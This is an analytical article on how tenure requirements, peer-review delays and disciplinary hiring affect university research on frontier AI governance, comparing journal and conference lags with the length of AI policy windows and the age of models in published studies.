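# Tenure, peer review and disciplinary journals as constraints on university research into frontier AI governance

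## How university research is judged and how AI policy is decided

Frontier AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions, standards and company practices meant to control the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. People do this work in governments, AI companies, think tanks and universities. The university researchers are unusual because colleagues in a single academic field decide whether they keep their jobs, based mainly on their peer-reviewed publications. Governments and companies often settle questions about new models within weeks or months. Critics think slow publication, hiring by discipline and the low standing of policy writing leave university researchers badly placed to inform these decisions. Defenders reply that slow checking and secure posts are what make academic advice worth having.

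### Getting a post and keeping it

Universities hire researchers into departments, such as political science, economics or computer science. In the United States, a new recruit usually starts as an assistant professor on the "tenure track". Tenure is a permanent post, which a university grants after a probationary period on the judgement of colleagues and outside referees. The usual terms come from the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors agreed with an association of colleges. Under the statement, probation should last no more than seven years, and afterwards a university may end a professor's appointment only for adequate cause, retirement or a financial emergency. Hundreds of colleges and universities have written the statement into their own policies, often word for word, according to the law-journal article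 *Academic Tenure and Academic Freedom* (1990).

The tenure clock is the fixed probationary period, which runs for seven years at Stanford University. The AAUP expects universities to give a year's notice to anyone denied tenure, so a university with a seven-year clock that strictly follows AAUP rules has to decide by the end of the sixth year.

The *Tenure-Track Handbook* (2025) of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences is a good example of how the tenure clock works. Senior colleagues review the candidate informally in the second year. A formal review for promotion to associate professor, which is still an untenured rank at Harvard, ordinarily comes in the fourth year, and the tenure review in the seventh. The candidate submits a curriculum vitae, copies of all publications, and statements on research, teaching and service (work for the department, the university or the profession). Harvard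 extends the clock for reasons such as childbirth and medical leave, but the handbook does not list journal delays among them. It instead suggests that candidates time important manuscripts so that peer review is finished before the penultimate year of their first appointment.

Tenure decisions depend heavily on letters from outside scholars. Harvard's department chair writes to "arm's-length" scholars, who have never advised, taught with or collaborated with the candidate, and asks them to compare the candidate with four or five leading figures in the field. Columbia University's *Tenure Review Guidelines* (2026) require at least ten independent letters, and departments outside the natural sciences list twenty possible referees to secure them. The tenured members of the department then vote, and if they approve, the case goes through faculty-wide and university-wide committees to the president.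 At Columbia, an internal candidate submits materials by February, the letters go out in late spring, and the file reaches the university-wide committee by mid-December.

Harvard FAS warns tenure candidates that how they define their field affects who writes the letters and whom the letter writers compare them with, and the department may change the definition. At Columbia University, a tenured post must also fill a need "demonstrably vital to a discipline central to the University's purposes", and a joint appointment requires a favourable vote from every department involved. A scholar of AI regulation with a joint appointment in law and computer science therefore has to convince both departments.

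Policy work can still count in a tenure file. Harvard has no formula for weighing research, teaching and service, and accepts that impact takes many forms. But Harvard FAS (2026) prescribes seven sections for the tenure file, of which two contain publication and citation information and none is reserved for policy work. A candidate would have to describe that work in the vitae or a personal statement.

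### From manuscript to accepted article

Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript by other specialists before a journal or conference accepts it. In the social sciences, authors normally submit a manuscript to one disciplinary journal at a time. A disciplinary journal serves a single academic field, and its editors judge work by that field's questions and methods. An editor reads the paper first and may reject it without consulting anyone, which is called a desk rejection. Otherwise the editor looks for two or three specialists to review it, usually unpaid and anonymously, and waits for their reports.

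Journals rarely accept a paper in the first round. If the paper isn't rejected, the author is usually invited to revise and resubmit it, and the same referees then judge the changes. Revising can mean new data, a new analysis or a different framing of the whole paper. An author whose paper is rejected at any stage starts again at another journal, often with new referees who want other changes. After acceptance, the paper is copy-edited and typeset, and sometimes waits for a place in a printed issue. Researchers call this delay the publication lag, though some measure it from first submission to acceptance and others from first submission to publication.

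A policy memo is a short document that advises decision-makers on a specific choice (longer ones are called policy reports). Its author can write it in days and send it straight to the official concerned without peer review. Skipping review saves time, but it weakens the memo as evidence for tenure, because nobody in the author's discipline has vouched for the contents.

### What different departments count

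The University of Pittsburgh's *Criteria and Guidelines for Promotion to Associate Professor with Tenure* (2024) are unusually concrete about political science. A candidate should have about six to eight peer-reviewed articles in a mix of leading general journals and good subfield journals, or a peer-reviewed book plus two or three separate articles. The department offers these numbers as indications, not requirements, but a candidate with five years before submitting the file would need more than one acceptance a year to meet the article count. Invited lectures, awards and databases strengthen a case but "cannot substitute for scholarly publications". The guidelines also repeat a school-wide instruction to take special care with interdisciplinary candidates and those whose contribution lies partly in its effect on society. A footnote seems to narrow this considerably, since the department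 does not normally apply the provision unless the third-year review discussed it.

Economics departments give more weight to articles. The department at American University (2022) judges scholarship mainly by output in peer-reviewed journals, but says no "magic number" of articles guarantees tenure. The University of North Texas department also counts books, chapters, grants and citations, but gives journal articles the most weight.

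In law, by contrast, students edit most American reviews, and their choices can affect a professor's chances of tenure, according to The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper. Editors at Vanderbilt Law School select articles in two cycles a year, which open in early February and in late July or early August, and publish them about six to twelve months after acceptance. Editors at the University of Chicago Law Review aim to read a submission within a few weeks and only occasionally ask an expert for an opinion. Authors may submit to many reviews at once, and an author with an offer can press a more prestigious review to decide before the offer expires, which is known as an expedite. Friedman (2018) argues in *Fixing Law Reviews* that students lack the capacity to evaluate faculty scholarship, particularly under that pressure. A law professor may therefore get a faster but less expert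 decision than a political scientist does.

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which have fixed deadlines and decision dates. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) advises universities on behalf of the Computing Research Association, a body of North American computing departments and laboratories. It ranks competitive conferences, some of which accept fewer than a fifth of submissions, equal to or above journals. It also recommends that committees recognise software, datasets, benchmarks, early dissemination and even law briefs, and it treats a professor's second appointment outside the university as normal. A given department may not follow this advice, but it suggests that a complaint about "academia" in general will fit a political scientist better than a computer scientist.

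All these rules are American, and none was written with AI governance in mind. British universities, which host some of the field's centres, generally confirm lecturers after a shorter probation, so anything that depends on the seven-year tenure clock applies there only partly.

### A subject without a department

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a regulator could check that an AI company really ran the safety tests it reports for a new model. Answering this requires technical AI governance, which is technical work that supports governance, such as methods for evaluating, verifying or monitoring AI systems. It also requires law, because inspectors need the right to enter premises and see records, and political science, where scholars have studied how inspection worked for other dangerous technologies.

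A regulator would want all of this in one document, but the researcher's referees probably would not. A political scientist may find the details of testing irrelevant, and a machine-learning reviewer may look for a new method and see only an application. The researcher could split the work into three papers for three audiences, but each paper would leave out what made the question useful. At the tenure review, somebody also has to decide which field's leading scholars should write the letters.

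Some universities have responded with centres outside the ordinary departments. One is Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, led jointly by a specialist in international relations and a specialist in machine learning. Such centres can bring the right people together but often cannot give them tenure.

### The policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of the policy window in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of how issues reached the agenda of the US federal government. He described three largely separate streams: problems that compete for attention, solutions that specialists develop, and politics, which covers elections, public mood and the willingness of those in power to act. He rejected the view that officials identify a problem, commission a range of solutions and pick the best. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo,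 Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises the policy window as an occasional, often fleeting opportunity to join the streams. According to the outline of Kingdon's account at Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, a window may open with a new problem, a change of government or a shift in national mood. It may close because the problem seems fixed, a crisis passes, a key person leaves or no single option emerges. Only some windows are predictable.

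For advice on AI, a policy window is a limited period when outside advice can still change a decision. Examples include a consultation on a draft rule and the weeks before a company decides how to release a model. The company example stretches Kingdon's idea, since he was writing about government.

Kingdon emphasised long preparation more than quick response. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention shifts suddenly, while workable solutions take far longer to develop. A proposal goes through what Kingdon called softening, in which specialists, academics among them, circulate, criticise and revise it until it looks technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the public and to politicians. Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. The people who succeed tend to have a solution ready and to be waiting for a problem to attach it to.

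### The argument and how to test it

The case against the universities comes down to four claims, the last of which is supposed to follow from the others.

1. Publication takes longer than the policy window stays open.
2. Policy writing earns little credit towards tenure.
3. Hiring favours work inside one discipline.
4. Therefore university researchers reach frontier AI policy late or not at all.

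One way to test the claim about timing is to compare publication lags in the journals and conferences where governance scholars publish with the dates on which consultations and other decisions opened and closed. Lags of years and windows of weeks would support the claim, but it could still be wrong for two reasons. An author can release a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, and officials can read it the same day. And if Kingdon is right about solutions prepared in advance, the lag matters only if the work goes out of date before its window opens. A legal analysis of inspection powers may stay useful for a decade, while a measurement of what one model can do may be out of date after the next release, so the test should also consider the age of the models in published studies.

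Written tenure rules and surveys of professors could help test the claim that policy memos earn no credit towards tenure. Rules that exclude memos, or professors who report that memos do not count, would support the claim, and evidence that departments reward them would count against it. But rules leave a great deal to judgement, as the Pittsburgh guidelines state, and surveys are a more reliable record of what people believe about committees than of what committees do. The best evidence would compare the tenure outcomes of similar candidates with and without policy work. There is already some reason to suspect that such work is undervalued. Reporting on a meeting of university leaders, Palissery (2026) writes in *Modernizing Academic Appointment and Advancement* that evaluators typically file community-engaged scholarship under service and often undervalue it, and that work such as developing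 standards tends to fall outside peer review.

Career records could be used to test the hiring claim. They would support it if researchers trained across fields get fewer permanent posts than equally productive colleagues trained in one, or wait longer for them, and contradict it if they do as well or better. The comparison is difficult because people who choose to cross fields may differ in ambition or ability from those who stay in one, and some leave universities for better jobs at policy organisations. A penalty in biology, for example, would also not establish one in AI governance, where universities might be competing for the few people available.

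The conclusion may not follow even if all three claims hold, because articles are only one way for a professor to reach an official. A computer scientist with twenty years' expertise may testify to a legislature without having written a paper on the bill. Testing the conclusion therefore requires dated lists of witnesses, advisers, expert-group members and cited authors, and a comparison of academics with think tanks and companies. A low academic share could have other causes, since companies hold information that outsiders lack and can afford full-time lobbyists. The tenure system would be a more likely cause if professors took part much more after tenure than before it, and if computer scientists became involved earlier than political scientists.

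### The case for slow, independent scholarship

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that the current pace of AI publication and weak standards for reproducing results reduce policymakers' power to make meaningful rules. A regulator who acts on a striking result that later fails to replicate has used up political capital on a mistake. They accept that AI governance has to be reactive, but want governments to demand three practices that other sciences adopted after crises of their own: registering a study's design in advance, running experiments large enough to detect the effect in question, and publishing negative results.

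This supports checking research more strongly than it supports delaying it. Most referees read a paper without rerunning its experiments, so a manuscript can go through two years of review with its central error uncorrected. By contrast, a team can register a study design and share its code in an afternoon. The extra months of peer review are justified only where they catch mistakes.

Officials also have to decide whom to believe. An official with forty memos can't assess them all, and a record of surviving expert criticism is a crude but usable signal. The forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* concedes that academia is bureaucratic and slow, but calls it the means by which the world tells "knowledge from quackery". One commenter answers that academia might solve the problem in a hundred years when the world needs an answer in ten. The exchange concerns technical research on making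 AI safe. Questions of institutional design change more slowly, so the objection has less force there.

The AAUP defends tenure on separate grounds, as a means to freedom of teaching, research and public speech, and to enough economic security to attract able people. A tenured professor can publish a finding that embarrasses an AI company or a government and still have a salary the next year, which few employees of either could count on. At the meeting that Palissery describes, some participants suggested abolishing tenure to encourage more innovative research, and others worried about what would then protect academic freedom. The protection is weaker during probation. The AAUP holds that probationary teachers should have the same academic freedom as everyone else, but they don't yet have the full security of tenure. A probationary researcher who wants to criticise AI policy depends on the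 good opinion of senior colleagues and is also under pressure to publish.

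## How long journals and conferences take, compared with policy deadlines

A probationary professor can't safely count a paper towards tenure until a journal accepts it, so the most useful measure of publication lag here is the time from first submission to acceptance. The best records come from economics. In *Publishing Economics*, Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022) gathered dates for 535 articles published in five leading economics journals in 2012 and 2013. They compared these with articles in three other social science journals (the American Political Science Review and two psychology journals) and two natural science journals (Nature and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences), then repeated the comparison for 2020.

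Months from first submission to acceptance:

| Journals | Year | Mean | Median | Slowest tenth took at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (5) | 2012–13 | 24.7 | 21 | 42 |
| Economics (5) | 2020 | 26.4 | 22 | 50 |
| Political science and psychology (3) | 2012–13 | 12.8 | 12 | 22 |
| Political science and psychology (3) | 2020 | 14.4 | 13 | 24 |
| Natural science (2) | 2012–13 | 5.8 | 5 | 9 |
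| Natural science (2) | 2020 | 7.2 | 6 | 13 |

The average economics article took more than two years, about twice as long as in the other social sciences and four times as long as in the natural sciences. These times had not improved by 2020. The pandemic can't explain that in economics, since the journals had accepted 87 percent of their 2020 articles by 1 April of that year.

These figures probably understate the wait for a typical author. They cover only published articles and leave out the months a paper spent at journals that rejected it before one accepted it. Lower-ranked journals decide faster, but many of their papers have already been rejected elsewhere. On the other hand, all ten journals are among the most selective in their fields, and none specialises in AI. The middle rows are the most relevant to a political scientist who writes about frontier AI, though they pool one political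 science journal with two in psychology.

### Time with authors and time with editors

Editors and referees account for only part of these delays. Hadavand and colleagues obtained the date of every stage for 241 articles in three of the five top economics journals. On average, the articles spent about ten months with editors and referees and about twelve months being revised by their authors.

The time authors hold papers also explains most of the difference between an ordinary paper and a very slow one. In the middle tenth of articles, ranked by speed, journals and authors each held the paper for about ten months. In the slowest tenth, journals held it for 18 months and authors for 26. Across the whole sample, authors' time accounts for 55 percent of the variance in total delay and journals' time for 26 percent. The rest arises because papers that are slow with one tend to be slow with the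 other. Hadavand and colleagues write that authors account for over half the variation at each of the three journals, but by their own figures, authors account for only about a quarter at one of them and the journal for 45 percent.

More than half of the authors took over six months to return their first revision, and a quarter took over a year. Some of this delay is surely procrastination, but some is work that the journal created. In the American Economic Association's *The pace of economics publishing* (2024), Hamermesh complains that many referees behave like unnamed co-authors, that editors pass on their demands unfiltered, and that authors' replies are sometimes longer than the paper. The time authors take to revise is therefore a poor guide to who is responsible for the delay.

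Among articles that went through the same number of review rounds, those that authors kept longer between rounds received fewer citations. Within the same journal, the time an article spent with the journal had no clear relation to citations. An additional round was associated with somewhat more citations, but the estimates are statistically weak. Citations measure attention from other scholars, so these results don't show whether slower review catches more errors, which is the benefit that would matter most to a regulator.

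Some economics journals work much faster. American Economic Review: Insights, which asks for little or no revision, took four months on average to accept the articles it published in 2020 and 2021, and accepted nine in ten of them within five months. Economic Inquiry lets authors choose a track on which editors either accept or reject a paper without asking for revisions. The slowest tenth of accepted papers on that track took at least seven and a half months, compared with at least 17 months on the ordinary track. Submissions with an author five to ten years past the doctorate, when tenure decisions usually fall, were over a third more likely to use the fast track. Because authors choose their own track, the policy may not have caused the whole difference in speed.

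### Political science: first decisions and acceptance

Political science journals mainly report the time to first decision, which can look short when the average includes desk rejections. Dolan and Lawless (2025), in *Annual Report to the Executive Council of the Midwest Political Science Association*, give an average of 35 days from submission to first decision at the American Journal of Political Science in 2024, the fastest in 25 years of records and down from 130 days in 2007. The editors desk-rejected 49 percent of submissions after an average of four days, which implies an average of about 65 days for the rest. Comparative Politics' *Review Data* (2026) gives a similar figure of 67 days for papers that went to outside reviewers in 2025.

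The American Journal of Political Science seemed to be even faster in 2025, at 29 days. But Berinsky and Reiter (2025) warn in *Mid-Year Report to the Executive Council of the Midwest Political Science Association* that a mid-year average is always too low, because it omits papers still waiting, some of which will be slow.

The American Political Science Review separates its first decisions by type, which is more informative. Tripp and Dion (2024), in *American Political Science Review Editorial Report*, give the medians for the team that took over in June 2020:

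- 10 days to a desk rejection
- 74.5 days to a rejection after review
- 89 days to an invitation to revise and resubmit

The American Political Science Review (2025) reports shorter median decision times since a new editorial team took over in June 2024. The previous team's medians were 84 days to reject a paper after review and 129.5 days to invite a revision. The new editors desk-reject more papers, usually rely on two outside reviews and ask reviewers to finish within three weeks.

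Journals rarely accept a paper at the first decision, even if they eventually publish it. The American Journal of Political Science accepted none of its 2024 submissions outright and invited revisions of 9 percent. Of the 120 first revisions it decided on, it accepted 64 percent, sent 22 percent back for another round and rejected 14 percent.

The editors' reports of both journals omit the time from submission to acceptance. The American Political Science Review prints both dates with each article, but Hadavand and colleagues pool them with those of the two psychology journals. Their median of about 13 months is the closest figure available. An invitation to revise takes roughly three months, which suggests that most of the wait comes after the first decision. This inference is rough, because the pooled figure includes psychology and dates from 2020, when the American Political Science Review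 was slower.

There is some evidence that political scientists can revise faster when they have to. Before handing over in June 2025, the editors of the American Journal of Political Science pressed authors to resubmit and tightened the rules on extensions. They received 147 revised manuscripts between January and May 2025, compared with 84 in the same months of 2024 and 93 in 2023.

### Law reviews and machine-learning conferences

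Legal scholars avoid most of this wait because student editors choose articles within weeks, without peer review. How long they wait depends mostly on when they finish the paper. A paper ready in early February, when the spring season opens, might have an offer in March, but one finished in April usually has to wait until late July or August. Authors can cite an accepted article as forthcoming, so the wait for printing matters little.

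Machine-learning conferences combine peer review with fixed dates. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a paper deadline of 6 May and scheduled decisions for 24 September, 141 days later. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) scheduled 120 days for its 2026 round, from 24 September 2025 to 22 January 2026. Authors can respond to reviewers before the decision, but the conference then accepts or rejects the paper without a year-long revision.

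A rejection can still delay a paper by months. Abstracts for ICLR 2027 were due on 18 September 2026, six days before NeurIPS announced its decisions, so an author who waited for the NeurIPS decision missed the deadline. The next deadline among the three largest general conferences is 22 January 2027, for the International Conference on Machine Learning (Huang, Mairal and colleagues, *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*), 120 days after the NeurIPS decisions.

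The conferences have kept to this calendar while submissions have multiplied, which has strained reviewing. NeurIPS received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). In *Governance Outruns Analysis*, Xing and Brian (2026) found that submissions to ICLR grew by 70 percent between two consecutive rounds and reviews by 62 percent, so the average paper received 3.83 reviews instead of 4.01.

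That is a small dilution, but the shortage of reviewers looks worse at ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for conferences on language processing. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions rose from 10,518 in January to 17,087 in May, while reviewers increased only from 8,633 to 10,636. In response, the organisers lowered the qualifications for reviewers and gave more work to authors with several submissions, and they conceded that the quality of reviews might suffer.

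A conference's fixed timetable can also change partway through, as ICLR's did in its 2026 round. Midway through the discussion period, somebody scraped and released the identities of authors and reviewers. According to ICLR (2026), the organisers then reset the scores, assigned new area chairs (the senior reviewers who recommend decisions) and substantially extended the final stage.

For 2027, ICLR has limited each author to 20 submissions, only one of which may lack an author qualified to review, meaning someone who has published at a major AI conference. The organisers acknowledge that this may constrain established interdisciplinary researchers. A lawyer and a political scientist without such publications could still submit one paper together on AI model audits, so the limit will rarely stop them. Acceptance may be the bigger obstacle. About a fifth of submissions to the 2026 conference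 had no author qualified to review. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these, and accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of papers by members of its programme committee.

### Ten policy windows

The table below lists ten decisions about AI from 2023 to 2026. The window for each starts on the date when an outsider could first have learned from public information that a decision was coming, and ends at the decision or the deadline for comments.

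| Decision | Opened | Closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Summit | 7 June 2023, announcement | 1 November 2023, first day | 147 |
| US guidelines on AI safety under Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023, signing | 26 July 2024, due date | 270 |
| Public comments for work under that order | 21 December 2023 | 2 February 2024 | 43 |
| California's SB 1047 | 7 February 2024, introduction | 29 September 2024, veto | 235 |
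| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 30 September 2024, first plenary | 10 July 2025, publication | 283 |
| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025, introduction | 29 September 2025, signing | 265 |
| Public comments on the US AI Action Plan | 6 February 2025 | 15 March 2025 | 37 |
| US review of state AI laws under Executive Order 14365 | 11 December 2025, signing | 11 March 2026, due date | 90 |
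| US executive order on frontier AI | May 2026, postponement | June 2026, signing | about 30 |
| US restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable | June 2026, release on a Tuesday | Friday of the same week | 3 |

Half of the windows stayed open for 90 days or less, though the list of decisions is a matter of judgement and a different list would give a different median. The EU's AI Act was slower, taking more than three years from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. That is long enough to publish in almost any journal, but negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models only in the later stages.

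Some of these windows were shorter than the dates suggest. In *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the UK government said it would host a summit "this autumn". It gave the exact dates only on 24 August, 69 days before the summit began, in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*. The two California bills concerned the safety duties of companies that develop the largest models, and the legislature fixed the text of both some weeks before the governor decided.

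The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), usually called Executive Order 14110, gave more notice than most. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for AI safety and security, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Timeline* of the order. But when NIST (2023) asked the public for information to help with this and its other tasks, it allowed 43 days for responses. In a letter on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's website, business groups asked for at least 60 more days. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) opened an even shorter comment period, yet NITRD, the federal office that ran it, lists 10,068 responses.

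The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Executive Order 14365, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to evaluate state AI laws. The last two rows of the table rest on press accounts. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline gave the government 90 days to assess frontier models, and that the signed order allows a more limited period before release. An outsider who hadn't seen the drafts could hardly have argued about the length of that period. McIntosh's opinion piece in Times Higher Education, *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*, reports that Anthropic released Fable on a Tuesday and that by Friday the US government had suspended foreign nationals' access to it on national security grounds.

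### One paper's timeline

Suppose a political scientist has finished a paper on how a regulator could inspect AI companies. The first journal sends it out for review and rejects it, and the second invites a revision and then accepts it. The table uses the American Political Science Review's median times from 2020 to 2023 for each journal's first decision. The times for the other steps are assumptions, given in a quick and a slow version.

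| Step | Quick (days) | Slow (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Review and rejection at the first journal | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Preparing the paper for the second journal (assumed) | 14 | 30 |
| Review and invitation to revise | 89 | 89 |
| Author's revision (assumed) | 90 | 180 |
| Second review and acceptance (assumed) | 60 | 89 |
| Total | 327.5 | 462.5 |

The totals come to about 11 and 15 months. Adding medians gives only rough totals, but they are not pessimistic. A 90-day revision is faster than most economists manage, and the pooled median for political science and psychology is 13 months at the accepting journal alone. The totals also leave out research and writing, a possible second rejection, and the roughly one-in-five chance that the editors want another round.

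Even the quick version takes longer than any window in the table of decisions. A finished paper submitted on the day the EU's process began would have missed the published code by more than six weeks. Without the first rejection, the quick version takes 239 days. A paper submitted on the opening day would then have been in time for the code, SB 53 and the guidelines under Executive Order 14110, but four days too late for the veto of SB 1047. At the four-month average of American Economic Review: Insights, a paper also submitted on the opening day would have made five of the ten windows.

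A policy may also be revoked before a paper about it is accepted. An article about Executive Order 14110, submitted on the day President Biden signed it, would have been accepted in January 2025 if acceptance took the average time in political science and psychology. President Trump revoked the order on the 20th of that month. At the economics average, the article would have been accepted a year after the revocation.

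### Research finished before the window opens

Kingdon's account suggests an objection to this argument. A journal's delay does not matter if a scholar has published the relevant work before the policy window opens.

NIST's comment period closed on 2 February 2024. At the average lag between submission and acceptance in political science and psychology, an author had to submit an article around 21 November 2022, nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to have it accepted by that date. An economist had to submit about a year earlier.

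Much useful research could have met those dates. NIST wanted help with evaluation, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and consensus-based standards, and scholars had studied auditing and standard-setting in other industries for decades. The Action Plan request was even more open to old research. It invited views on chips, export controls, procurement, intellectual property and many other topics, in at most 15 pages, a length that suits a summary of existing knowledge. Articles that tested particular models would have been less useful, since the models would have been at least a year old.

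Early preparation could have helped with only part of the review of state laws. A law professor could have published an analysis of the federal government's power to override state law at any time in the past century, and it would still have been relevant in December 2025. But Governor Newsom signed SB 53 only on 29 September 2025, 163 days before the review was due. An article on the signed law, submitted that day to the first journal in the worked example, would still have been in peer review at the second journal when the review of state laws was due.

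Slow journals do little harm in the shortest windows. Nobody at a university, think tank or company can do new research in three days, so the government could draw only on what people already knew, and a scholar who has studied export controls for twenty years may be better placed than a fast writer. Much the same applies to comment periods of five or six weeks. Publication lag does the most damage in windows of roughly three to nine months, which make up six of the ten. A policy organisation can carry out and publish a new study in that time, but a professor cannot get the same study through a journal, though a preprint would avoid the wait.

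Preparation is also easier when researchers can predict the next policy meeting. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) presents the Seoul meeting of 21 and 22 May 2024 as a successor to the one at Bletchley Park, which had ended 201 days earlier. A researcher whose work was not ready for the first summit could aim for the second, or for a later one if the work was slow.

The objection also depends on journals publishing such work before anyone in government wants it. Dolan and Lawless attribute the rise in desk rejections at the American Journal of Political Science to submissions that its editors do not regard as political science, including opinion pieces, review essays and manuscripts with neither data nor a theoretical argument. A paper that describes five ways to inspect an AI laboratory and compares their costs could easily be counted among these submissions. Its author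 would have to connect it to a theory of regulation or a dataset on past inspections, which takes time.

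## How old the AI models in published studies are

A published paper may describe an outdated AI model because journals are slow, or because the researchers started with a model that others had already surpassed. Three audits from 2026 measured how far published tests lag behind the technology. They cover applied fields such as medicine, law and education, not governance, so they are relevant here mainly because governance scholars and officials rely on this kind of evidence about AI.

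### The distance from the best available model

The largest audit is *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). Its two authors searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers dated January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). Of the 112,303 results, they kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. An AI model sorted and read the papers, and the two authors separately coded a sample of 450 to check its work.

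The researchers compared models of different ages using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to those two. Only differences between scores are meaningful. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, which is 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 142.0.

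For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap across the 12,668 papers they could score was 10.45 points. Epoch AI's frontier scores rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so the best model in the typical paper was roughly ten months of progress behind the frontier. About 17 percent of papers tested the best model available and had no gap.

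The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. Researchers moved to newer models, but the models they tested improved only about two-thirds as fast as the frontier.

A single score hides a specialised model's strengths. The choice of model to represent each paper was also a weak point in the audit. The two authors agreed on a paper's main model in only 72 percent of the cases they both included. Their protocol called for a halt at that level of agreement, but they continued and used a mechanical rule that picked the highest-scoring model listed. Other rules give median gaps of up to 14 points, so the choice of model probably doesn't exaggerate the result. The gap also remains positive on two other capability scales.

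### Older models, weaker models and unreported settings

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three reasons why a test may understate what AI can do. The first is temporal lag, where the tested model is older than the best one available at the time of the test. The second is tier lag, where researchers test a weaker model although the same developer has a stronger one from about the same date, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. The third is unreported settings. A model may do much better if it can reason at length before answering or use tools such as web search, so readers need to know whether it could.

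Faster journals would not reduce tier lag, which researchers could remove on the day of the test by choosing the stronger version. The size of this lag is uncertain. The median difference was 12.63 points among the 4,014 papers for which a stronger version existed, but the audit counts only those papers, so the median could not have been zero or negative. For most of them, the audit compares GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose listed release dates are exactly 90 days apart, the longest interval it allows. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 is a day earlier, and using that date lowers the median to 8.54.

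Of 524 papers with available full text that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2 percent stated whether the mode was on. Only 5.6 percent of papers on models that could use tools disclosed whether the models had access to them. When a paper omits these settings and reports a failure, a reader can't tell whether a different setting would have prevented it.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" or language models in general when the researchers had tested only particular models. This practice has become more common. Papers with negative conclusions had not tested significantly older or weaker models than papers with positive ones, so the use of such models is not obviously due to sceptics.

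### The wait between test and publication

The 10.45-point gap is measured as of the day of the test, so in principle it excludes the time a paper spends in review. But only 18.4 percent of the 4,757 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could search gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, and they repeated the calculation with other assumptions.

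| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 |
| 90 days | 12.63 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 270 days | 7.74 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |

The headline figure depends on the publication lag, which the audit didn't measure. If the tests took place longer ago, the best model available at the time was weaker, so the gap between it and the model tested was smaller. For the 746 papers that state their test date and have a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. That is the best available estimate of how far behind researchers are when they run their tests, although these papers aren't typical, because medical papers state the date far more often than coding papers do.

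The political science and psychology journals described earlier took a median of about 13 months to accept a paper. If the frontier advances 12.5 points a year, a result from the best model available on the day of submission would be 13 or 14 points behind the frontier by the time the paper was accepted. At a slow journal, the wait alone could add more than the median gap in the whole audit.

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, measured the age of the AI models tested in 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026: 25 journal articles, 14 preprints and one laboratory report. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days at publication, with medians of 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, the developer had already released a successor to at least one of the tested models.

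Iacono hand-picked the studies to cover a wide range of tasks, so the figures can't describe the field as a whole. The contrast between journals and preprints does match *Frontier Lag*, where the median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for papers on arXiv, the main preprint server in computing. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference at the time of testing, because the 180-day assumption applies to preprints as well. An author who posted a paper within weeks of the test had stronger models to choose from than the calculation allows.

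Preprints don't always test current models. Three posted on one day in July 2026 had tested models that were 455 to 722 days old. Some journal authors added newer models during revision, but only three of Iacono's 40 studies clearly reran their tests on a successor model, which suggests that most authors don't use the months of review this way.

Iacono also warns that age alone does not make a finding wrong. A newer model may perform no better on the task, and a study of how doctors came to trust a particular system remains evidence about those doctors. Age does limit how far a conclusion extends. If GPT-4o reached a given score in September 2024, that result remains true of GPT-4o at that date, but it may stop being true of language models in general within months.

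### Tests that nobody can repeat

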